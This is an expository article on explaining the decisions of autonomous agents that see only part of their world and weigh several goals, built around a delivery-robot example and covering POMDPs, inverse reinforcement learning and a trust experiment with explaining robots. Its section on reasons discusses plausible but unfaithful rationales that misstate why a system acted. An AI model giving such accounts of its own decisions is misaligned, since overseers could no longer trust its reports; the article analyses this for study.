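# Explaining the decisions of autonomous agents under partial observability and multiple objectives

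## What a decision under partial observation depends on

An autonomous agent is a machine or program, such as a delivery robot or a software repair tool, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals that people set. Explaining one of its decisions means telling a person why it acted as it did. That person may be a customer with a late package, an engineer looking for a fault or an investigator after an accident. Most real agents' decisions are hard to explain because the agents see only part of their surroundings and pursue several conflicting goals. Researchers call the limited view partial observability, meaning that the agent's observations do not determine the state of the world. They call each goal an objective, meaning one dimension on which to score outcomes, such as travel time or collisions.

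A delivery robot has to carry a package across a building. It can take a corridor or a detour, but it cannot see from where it stands whether the corridor is crowded.

| Route | Travel time | Expected collisions if the corridor is crowded | Expected collisions if it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 minutes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Detour | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The robot's choice depends on two numbers that someone watching it can't see. Let p be the probability it assigns to the corridor being crowded, and let w be the number of minutes of delay it treats as equivalent to one collision. The average penalty is 4 + 0.5wp for the corridor and 10 for the detour, and the robot takes the route with the lower penalty. With w = 40 and p = 0.2, the corridor's penalty is 4 + 0.5 × 40 × 0.2 = 8, so the robot takes the corridor.

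### A world the agent cannot fully see

The standard model of such a choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers developed it, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied their techniques to planning in artificial intelligence. The paper's example is a robot that moves and senses unreliably in a large office building. It can overshoot a turn or mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. It may become almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth.

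A POMDP consists of:

- S, a set of states, the ways the world might be. For the delivery robot the state that matters is "crowded" or "clear".
- A, a set of actions, such as taking the corridor, taking the detour or using a sensor.
- T(s, a, s′), the transition probabilities: the chance that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a), the reward: the expected immediate gain from taking action a in state s. A cost is a negative reward.
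- Ω, a set of possible observations, such as a sensor reading of "crowded" or "clear".
- O(s′, a, o), the observation probabilities: the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

If the agent can see the state, Ω and O are unnecessary and this is an ordinary Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

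When the state is hidden, the latest observation is often not enough to choose a good action. A robot that reacts only to that observation does the same thing in every hallway that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". The robot needs memory, but instead of storing its whole history it can keep a belief, written b(s), the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given everything it has done and observed. The belief is a sufficient statistic, so if the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the past would tell it more about the present state or raise its expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action.

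This helps with explanation because, if the policy depends only on the belief, past observations affected the action only through the belief. A person may still want to see those observations to judge whether the belief was reasonable.

An agent that keeps only the most probable state can choose a worse action. At p = 0.4, the corridor is more likely clear than crowded, so a delivery robot that assumed it was clear would expect a cost of 4 and go in. The true expected cost is 4 + 0.5 × 40 × 0.4 = 12, which is higher than the cost of the detour.

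Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that agents built on large language models commonly work from a growing text log of actions and observations and keep no explicit probabilities over hidden states. Someone who wants to know what such an agent believed therefore has no stored probabilities to look up. Two logs that support exactly the same probabilities can also lead to different actions because their wording or order differs.

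### How evidence changes a belief

Bayes' rule fixes how the belief should change. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the agent acts but before it receives the new observation. Multiplying by O then shifts weight toward the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

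Suppose the delivery robot starts from p = 0.2 and has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the corridor is crowded. Taking a reading moves nobody, so the prediction step leaves the 0.2 alone. A "crowded" reading can come about in two ways. The corridor is crowded and the sensor is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or the corridor is clear and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So the new belief is

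p = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69

At p = 0.69, the corridor's cost is about 17.8, so the robot takes the detour. If the reading had been "clear", p would have dropped to about 0.03 and the robot would have stayed on the corridor route.

After the sensor detected a crowd, the chance that there was one was 69%, because crowds were uncommon to begin with and so almost a third of "crowded" readings are false alarms. If the detour is explained only by saying that a 90% accurate sensor detected a crowd, a listener would probably conclude that the chance was 90%. An explanation that cites the reading but leaves out the starting belief is therefore misleading, even if it is true.

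The prediction step matters when the agent's actions change the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that would move off either end stays where it is. The agent starts out equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, but before it observes anything, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then does not see the goal, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero and those of squares 1, 2 and 4 scale up to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, those three probabilities are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in square 4 only because it moved and did not see the goal, so a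 list of what it did see would not explain its confidence. The prediction step is also easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted it by mistake, which gives wrong probabilities wherever the state can change.

### Several objectives

So far the reward has been a single number. With several objectives, it becomes a vector with one component for each. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets up the problem this way. For the delivery robot, the components are minutes and collisions, and lower is better for both. At p = 0.2, the expected outcome is (4, 0.1) for the corridor and (10, 0) for the detour.

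One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A plan that no other plan dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto-optimal plans together make up the Pareto front. At p = 0.2, both of the robot's routes are on the front, whereas a 12-minute detour without collisions would not be. *MO-Playground* (2026), which presents a system for training robots on several objectives at once, treats it as usual that no single policy is best on every objective. Which plans are Pareto-optimal can depend on the belief. If the robot were certain that the corridor was clear, the corridor's (4, 0) would dominate the detour, and no amount of concern about collisions could justify the detour.

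To choose among Pareto-optimal plans, the agent needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns the scores on several objectives into one number. The most common is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a preference weight and adds the results. These weights set how much one unit of an objective counts relative to one unit of another. Hayes and colleagues use positive weights that sum to 1. On that scale, w = 40 becomes a weight of 1/41 for a minute and 40/41 for a collision, and the ranking of the routes stays the same.

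Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, in *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, write the value of an action as the product b**Aw**, where b is the belief as a row of probabilities, **A** is a matrix with a row for each hidden state and a column for each objective, and **w** is a column of weights. For the corridor, the row of **A** for "crowded" is (4, 0.5) and the row for "clear" is (4, 0). Multiplying by the belief (p, 1 − p) gives the expected outcome (4, 0.5p), and multiplying that by the weights (1, w) gives 4 + 0.5wp, as before. Because p and w affect this value only through their product, two robots with quite different beliefs and weights can act alike.

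Objectives may need to be kept separate during planning because the weights for combining them into a single reward are not always known by then. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes such cases in response to some researchers' view that a single reward is adequate for every task with multiple objectives. For instance, the price of pollution may become known only when someone has to pick a plan. A planner can prepare by computing a set of plans that contains a best one for any price. In other cases, a person chooses from the set directly and never states a weight.

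For explanation, Hayes and colleagues have a better argument for keeping objectives separate. Suppose a robot runs into a vase and destroys it, and someone asks why. An agent with one combined score can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. An agent with separate objectives can report that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to practically nothing but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. A person could then argue that the agent overestimated the danger to the dog, which would be an error in its predictions, or that the estimate was right but saving the vase was worth the extra risk, which would be an error in its weights. These errors need different fixes, and the combined score does not show which one occurred.

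Weighted sums do have limits. Suppose a third route takes 8 minutes with 0.09 expected collisions. Among the three routes it is Pareto-optimal at p = 0.2, since it is quicker than the detour and a little safer than the corridor. Yet no value of w selects it. It beats the corridor only if w is above 400 and beats the detour only if w is below about 22. Hayes and colleagues call the set of plans that some weighted sum would select the convex hull, and the third route lies outside it. (A robot that may choose by lottery has no use for this route anyway. Taking the corridor one time in three and the detour otherwise averages 8 minutes and about 0.03 collisions.)

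If the rule is not a weighted sum, it also matters whether the agent applies it before or after averaging over outcomes. Suppose a building manager objects only when collisions exceed 0.15 per trip. At p = 0.2 the corridor averages 0.1 collisions over many trips, which is within the limit, but any single trip with a collision exceeds it. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, and cares about average performance, with a patient who will undergo a treatment once. The company should score the average outcome, while the patient should average the scores of the possible outcomes. The two calculations always agree for a weighted sum but can favour different plans under a non-linear rule, so an explanation of such a choice has to make clear which one the agent used. The standard solution methods for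 POMDPs also don't work with non-linear rules, as Roijers and colleagues note, because they need a score that adds up step by step.

People sometimes state preferences about the belief itself. *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) describes a robot on a spaceship that has lost communication with the ship and does not know which of the two is broken. Its user wants it to repair itself if there is a "high" likelihood that it is broken, and otherwise to repair the ship if there is a "high" likelihood that the ship is broken. The user leaves "high" undefined, and the planner computes the thresholds. The delivery robot could also follow a rule of this sort, such as "take the detour if the chance of a crowd is above 30%", which produces exactly the same choices as w = 40.

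### Reasons that justify and reasons that operate

The robot takes the detour after the "crowded" reading, although there is still a 31% chance that the corridor is empty. If it is empty, whether the robot chose wrongly depends on whether we judge its choice by all the facts or by what it knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses a parallel case from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which flipping the light switch at home will, by an unforeseeable coincidence, badly burn the neighbour. One ought not to flip the switch relative to all the facts, but one may relative to what one knows.

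For an agent with a limited view, the soundness of an action has to depend on what the agent believes. An action is sound if it is best, or good enough, given the agent's belief and its proper objectives, which exclude any it should not be serving. The detour is sound by this test even if the corridor turns out to be empty. The test does not cover the quality of the belief, so a robot with a broken sensor can act soundly on a belief that is badly wrong.

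Knowing that an action is sound does not tell us why the agent took it. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone acts. In the encyclopedia's example, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but that reason played no part in her decision. An agent can also have a motivating reason without a normative one. In Parfit's example, someone jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief supplied a motivating reason, but there was no normative reason to jump. If the canal was frozen, there was also a reason not to jump, which the jumper never noticed.

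The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can be aware of two good reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Someone who vacuums early in the morning may know both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but may have acted for only one of those reasons. A list of true considerations that favour an action, all known to the agent, therefore does not show which of them led the agent to act.

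An artificial agent's operative reasons are the beliefs, weights and computations that produced its action. The term does not imply that a robot deliberates as people do. Suppose the delivery robot's software contains a leftover rule that always selects routes past the charging station, the station is on the detour, and the rule determines the route before the program uses p. The detour is still sound at p = 0.69 and w = 40, and "The corridor was probably crowded" is still true and a good justification. But the robot took the detour because of the rule, and it will do so again even when the corridor is clear.

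Even when the program works as intended, the agent's reason for the detour is its belief about the crowd, not the crowd itself. The encyclopedia gives the parallel example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so her infidelity cannot explain the killing, but his belief can. Similarly, "it took the detour because the corridor was crowded" is false whenever the corridor was empty, while "because it put the chance of a crowd at 0.69" is true either way.

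A stated rationale is the set of reasons that an agent, or a system speaking for it, gives in words for an action. It is faithful if it matches the operative reasons, and plausible if it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on this distinction for programs that process language. They describe a component that learns from human explanations how to write explanations for a model's decisions. Its explanations may well be convincing, but they are not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its decisions. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

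Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Testing the model itself can help, for example by deleting the supposedly decisive input and checking whether the decision changes. Researchers could test the delivery robot's rationale by setting p to zero, and if the robot still takes the detour, the crowd was not the reason.

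Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and range of inputs. If a robot actually compared 17.8 with 10, the explanation "A crowd was likely, and collisions count for much more than minutes" would be fairly faithful, even though it leaves out both numbers.

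### What the explanation has to include

A simpler robot can see the whole building, and its only goal is to arrive quickly. When a cart blocks the corridor, the robot takes the detour. Its operator can explain the choice by pointing to the cart and naming the goal, and a listener can look to confirm that the cart is there.

The corridor may not actually be crowded when the delivery robot avoids it, so the explanation has to include the robot's belief that it is, 0.69, and the evidence for that belief, which was a starting probability of 0.2 and one "crowded" reading from a sensor that errs one time in ten. It also has to include the weights, because a robot with the same belief but w = 10 would have taken the corridor, at a cost of about 7.5. Crowds and minutes alone cannot explain some of the robot's actions. If it first goes to the corridor entrance for a better look and then turns back,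 it has spent time on a route it did not take. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, since in general every action does both. An explanation of the trip to the entrance has to include the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting without it.

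## Why one action fits many beliefs and preferences

An observer who cannot look inside the delivery robot cannot fully work out its reasons from seeing it take the detour. The corridor costs 4 + 0.5wp and the detour costs 10, so the robot takes the detour whenever wp exceeds 12. The observer can therefore infer that the product is above 12, but many combinations of p and w satisfy that condition.

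### Two robots on the same detour

Robot A puts the chance of a crowd at 0.2 and counts a collision as 80 minutes of delay. Robot B puts the chance at 0.8 and counts a collision as 20 minutes. The expected delay in the corridor is 4 + 0.5 × 80 × 0.2 = 12 minutes for A and 4 + 0.5 × 20 × 0.8 = 12 minutes for B, so both take the detour, and by the same margin. A does so because it gives collisions a high weight, and B because it expects a crowd, so an explanation that is right for one is wrong for the other. Confusing the two matters in practice, because if the corridor is in fact crowded one day in five, only B's belief needs correcting.

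Each robot has a switching point, the belief at which the two routes cost the same. Setting 4 + 0.5wp equal to 10 gives p = 12/w. Robot A therefore takes the corridor when p is below 0.15, and Robot B takes it when p is below 0.60. A test separates the robots if it leaves one robot's p below its switching point and the other's above. Each bracket in the table gives the cost of the corridor, then the cost of the detour.

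| Test | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Detour (12 against 10) | Detour (12 against 10) |
| Both learn that the corridor is crowded | Detour (44 against 10) | Detour (14 against 10) |
| Both learn that the corridor is clear | Corridor (4 against 10) | Corridor (4 against 10) |
| Both get a "clear" reading from a 90% accurate sensor | Corridor (5.1 against 10) | Corridor (7.1 against 10) |
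| Both get a "clear" reading from a 65% accurate sensor | Corridor (8.7 against 10) | Detour (10.8 against 10) |
| Both beliefs set to 0.5 | Detour (24 against 10) | Corridor (9 against 10) |

Showing the robots the true state is the obvious test, and it fails. Once they know about the crowd their beliefs no longer differ, and any robot with w above 12 avoids a crowd it is sure of. Good evidence fails for much the same reason, because a "clear" reading from the 90% sensor carries both robots past their switching points. The poor sensor does better. A starts only just above its switching point, so weak evidence is enough to move it into the corridor, while B needs more. (Offering each robot a scan at a price in minutes could also tell them apart.)

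Setting both beliefs to 0.5 is the most informative of these tests because the tester then knows p and can treat the choice as evidence about w. A detour means w is above 24, and a trip down the corridor means it is below 24. An engineer can run this test on a robot that stores p as a number. With the poor sensor, the tester sees that the robots differ but can't tell how without knowing what each believed beforehand.

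### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward that could explain it. Economists have long tried to do the same with people's choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at similar mathematics independently. The largest published application they know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A recovered reward can therefore be useful, but other rewards may fit the same behaviour.

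Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and, in the simplest case, that the watcher knows the agent's entire policy. Even so, many reward functions make that policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This convention gives an answer, but it can be a poor guide to the agent's true reward. Suppose a watcher knows that p = 0.2 and sees the detour. Any w above 60 fits, and the detour's advantage, 0.1w − 6, grows with w, so the convention would select the largest weight the watcher allows. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023) meet the same difficulty in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* when they estimate a user's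 weights from a disagreement with a planner.

More can be said if the agent's choices are a little noisy. A common assumption, called softmax, is that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. The frequencies then carry information about how much better one action is than another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what remains unknown, following a proof by Magnac and Thesmar from 2002. If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities in the same environment, they differ only by a term that depends on a score Φ for each state:

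R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − β Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′)

Here β is the discount factor and T gives the transition probabilities. The altered reward adds Φ(s) for the current state and subtracts the discounted value of Φ expected at the next state. Each subtracted term cancels with the term added at the next step, so the change doesn't favor any course of action. Φ can be any function of the state, and more data from the same environment will not determine which one it is.

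All of this assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. Any reward then fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour. Another of their constructions reverses both the reward and the planner. The delivery robot's reward could favour long trips and many collisions, and with a planner that minimises reward, the robot would drive exactly as it does now.

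Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest story doesn't rule out the contrived ones, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and a program that generates the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce one of the silly pairs, so these are among the simplest. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs to its program. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than these, because it has to record human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The formal results hold only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define.

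They conclude that a watcher needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely reward that observation alone can't supply. This is less of a problem for a robot whose engineers wrote the planner, because they can read in its code how it turns weights into routes. If the planner was produced by training, they have no such code to read.

### When the beliefs are hidden as well

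In the standard version of the problem, an observer sees the state that the agent acts on. Under partial observability, the agent acts on a belief that the observer does not see, so both the belief and the preferences behind each choice are unknown.

Economists have met the same problem when studying people. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) uses the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski considers two types of proposer, one who cares only about their own payoff and one who cares equally about both players' payoffs, and gives each three possible beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six combinations lead to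 an offer of exactly half.

In two of those four, the proposer is selfish. One of them believes that the chance of acceptance is the offer divided by what the proposer would keep, reaching certainty at an even split. If the sum is $10, offering $4 means keeping $6 with a probability of 4/6, worth $4 on average. Offering $5 means keeping $5 for sure, and offering $6 means keeping only $4, so this proposer offers half out of fear of rejection.

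Economists often assume that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski finds this generally implausible, since people trying to learn the true probabilities face the same problems of limited data as economists do. In the delivery robot example, suppose records put the frequency of crowds at 20% and a watcher assumes that both robots know this. The watcher will conclude from the detours that w is above 60 for each robot, which is true of A, but B's weight is 20. Manski would rather ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. If a robot stores its belief, the watcher can read it instead of asking.

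When an agent can't see all of its surroundings, its actions may not reveal what it wants. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a neural network that learns from past behaviour to predict how simulated agents will move around a grid. The paper reports that blind agents cannot express a preference in their movements, so the network falls back on its predictions for agents in general. It also reports that past behaviour did little to distinguish agents that could see a 7 × 7 area from those that could see 9 × 9.

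### How people infer beliefs and desires together

People nevertheless guess at each other's beliefs and desires all the time, often from a few seconds of movement. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how they do this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, using animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck may come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, and a building hides the far one. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not there.

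Baker and colleagues modelled this as inference run backwards through a POMDP. The model multiplies four probabilities for each possible combination of beliefs, desires, percepts (what the student sees) and situation:

- the probability of the combination's starting belief, desires and situation before any movement
- the probability of the percepts given the situation
- the probability of the updated belief given the percepts and the starting belief
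- the probability of the actions given the updated belief and the desires

Combinations with a larger product are better explanations of the walk.

Sixteen participants, after one exclusion, watched the animations and rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he believed was in the far spot. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three alternatives. In the first alternative, the student already knew where the trucks were. In the second, walking took him no effort. The third predicted the ratings from simple motion cues, such as whether he moved towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlations with human judgements across 73 scenarios, using scenarios that the researchers had not used to fit that model.

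| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Motion cues did as well as the full model on beliefs but were the worst of the four on desires. Leaving beliefs out of the model also made its account of desires worse, which supports the view that people infer beliefs and desires together.

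In a second experiment, participants saw only the agent's path, knew which food carts the agent preferred, and had to infer where the carts were. Across 19 scenarios and 176 participants, the full model's correlation with participants' judgments was 0.91, while none of the alternative models exceeded 0.63.

The inference depends on assuming that the student is approximately rational. He updates his beliefs sensibly and doesn't walk further than he needs to, given what he believes and wants, though the model uses a softmax rule to allow for occasional poor choices. If he might wander for no reason, his trip around the building would not be evidence of what he wanted for lunch. Because he avoids unnecessary walking, the trip shows that he thought he might find a better meal, and his return shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

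A strong liking for Mexican food and a faint hope of finding it can still justify the same trip as a mild preference and a confident expectation. The model starts with roughly equal probabilities over a grid of beliefs and desires, then averages over the combinations that fit the observed behavior. This gives a reasonable guess, but the guess depends partly on the starting probabilities.

The high correlations mean that the model predicts what people infer. They don't measure whether people infer correctly, since the animated student had no real beliefs to compare the inferences with. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the 78 scenarios they generated, which did not fit the assumption of rationality. They suggest that this assumption may be accurate for walking towards food but mislead people in settings where others plan badly. It could well mislead people about an artificial agent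 with an odd planner.

### What varied observations can settle

Inference from behaviour need not rely on a single action, and there are theorems on how much varied observations help. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. If the observer can make actions lead anywhere among a fixed set of states, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, recovers the reward as fully as theory allows. For softmax agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two suitably different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. Changing the environment helps because the formula for R′ above contains the transition probabilities T. A false reward that mimics the true one in one building will therefore usually stop doing so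 in a building where the same actions lead elsewhere. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two environments are enough.

The tester has to vary the robots' beliefs, though, and not only the length of the detour. Suppose the tester changes only the length. The corridor has a cost of 12 for each robot, so both give up the detour once it takes longer than 12 minutes. This shows that wp = 16 for both, and testing more lengths would show nothing else. Suppose the tester then puts a crowd in plain view, so that both robots are certain it is there, and varies the length again. A gives up the detour at 44 minutes and B at 14. That gives w = 80 for A and w = 20 for B, and dividing 16 by each weight gives p = 0.2 for A and p = 0.8 for B. The reply therefore succeeds in this small world, because the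 tester can recover both w and p from behaviour alone.

It succeeds because the tester has assumed that the robots minimise expected cost and care only about minutes and collisions. The reversed robot, which wants collisions and always fails to get them, would produce the same test results. If a robot had an extra objective, such as passing the charging station on the detour, and valued it at 3 minutes, the first test would wrongly suggest wp = 22 instead of 16. A tester who thought to check with the corridor visibly clear would discover this, because the robot would keep taking the detour until the detour exceeded 7 minutes instead of 4.

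Coarser observations leave a range of possible values. Bramblett and Srivastava prove that when a rule compares a belief with a threshold, and the agent has a limited number of steps, the possible thresholds fall into finitely many regions within which the expected cost doesn't change. The delivery robot shows why. If it always starts at p = 0.2 and has only its 90% sensor, its belief is always 0.2, 0.69 after a "crowded" reading, or 0.03 after a "clear" one. Even a watcher who knows these beliefs, and sees the robot take the detour at the first two and the corridor at the third, can conclude only that w is between just over 60 and about 440.

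This ambiguity matters even if the aim is only to predict what the agent will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that prediction can fail even when the agent maximises a utility that the watcher can observe, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the watcher has seen it. In the paper's example, a medical AI that chooses between two treatments now has to treat patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the watcher has seen, but they would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments for the new patients. From the data, the watcher can infer only that the AI's estimate of the first treatment's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. That range includes both negative and positive values, so the watcher can't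 rule out either choice.

Observing the agent in several environments narrows such ranges, but some beliefs still cannot be inferred. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decision is fair in one common sense, that the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real utility relates to the recorded one, the range in the medical example widens to −1 to 1. It narrows only to −0.64 to 0.82 if the observer knows that the AI's own idea of health agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health.

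A further difficulty for explanation is that the action is usually over. An investigator asking about last Tuesday's detour can put a crowd in front of the robot today and measure the weight the robot gives it, provided that nobody has changed the software since. The investigator can't measure the robot's belief about last Tuesday's corridor, because no test today can vary the length of a detour already taken. If the weight turns out to be 80, the investigator knows only that p was above 0.15 that day, so the robot could have thought a crowd unlikely or been sure of one.

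## Reporting what the agent believed

An investigator would not have to reconstruct what the robot believed last Tuesday if the robot had reported it at the time. A robot that plans with a POMDP stores its belief as numbers, and a short program can put those numbers into prepared sentences. (If a neural network holds the belief, someone has to recover the numbers first.)

### Sentences filled in from the model

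Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote such a program for a scout robot that enters buildings ahead of a human teammate and declares each one safe or dangerous. The program has six templates, and each takes its content from one part of the POMDP. The table adapts them to the delivery robot after its "crowded" reading, when p = 0.69.

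| What the template reports | Sentence for the delivery robot | What the listener still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | "I am taking the detour." | Any reason for it |
| Confidence | "I am 69% confident that the corridor is crowded." | The evidence, and how likely a crowd must be before the robot turns away |
| Likely outcome | "I would expect 0.35 collisions in the corridor." | Whether a crowd is likely or just very dangerous |
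| Sensor reading | "My sensor detected a crowd." | How often the sensor is wrong, and how common crowds are |
| Sensor reliability | "My sensor misses 10% of crowds." | What the sensor detected this time |
| Expected reward for each goal | "The detour will avoid collisions. It will slow me down." | How large either effect is, and how the robot weighs them |

The program calculates the likely outcome by averaging over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability in the belief. In the paper's examples, the scout is 67% confident that a doctor's office is safe and puts the chance of injury at 33% for someone who enters without protective gear. These two figures carry the same information because any danger in the building injures an unprotected person. The delivery robot's belief, however, can't be worked out from its expected 0.35 collisions alone. That figure comes from a 69% chance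 of a crowd and 0.5 collisions per crowd, but a 35% chance of a crowd that always caused a collision would give the same result.

The sensor reliability figure comes from the robot's model of its own sensors, the observation function O in the POMDP. If the sensor breaks and nobody updates the model, an explanation that cites the figure becomes false, though it is still faithful to the robot's reasoning.

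For the last template, the program calculates the expected reward for each goal separately and picks a favourable or unfavourable sentence based on its sign. A detour that adds six minutes therefore gets the same sentence as one that adds sixty, although the program has both amounts and could print them.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a second model on people's explanations of an agent's actions. Filling a template from the agent's own model ties the explanation more closely to the agent, but the explanation can still be unfaithful. If the leftover charging-station rule chose the delivery robot's route, the confidence template would still report 69%.

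### What the sentences did for the scout's teammates

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested the templates in an online game. Each participant played three eight-building missions with a simulated scout. The scout entered each building first and gave its verdict, and the participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the town again.

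One version of the scout was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Each version came with one of four kinds of message:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with readings from the chemical sensor and the camera
- the verdict with readings from the chemical sensor, the camera and a microphone
- the verdict with a confidence figure, such as 78%

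The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed 202 after excluding 18 with incomplete records.

| Measure | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission success, both scouts | 65.0% | 58.9% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| Mission success, faulty scout | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions, faulty scout | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
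| Felt understanding (1 to 7), faulty scout | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

Reporting readings from two sensors did not significantly change mission success. Someone who distrusts the camera learns little from being told that it detected no gunmen. The microphone can pick up a hostile conversation that the camera misses, so adding its reading as a third lets the participant check the camera's. The confidence figure helps because the scout's belief was less certain when the sensors disagreed, so its mistaken "safe" verdicts came with lower figures. A participant could follow a simple rule, such as ignoring any verdict below 75%.

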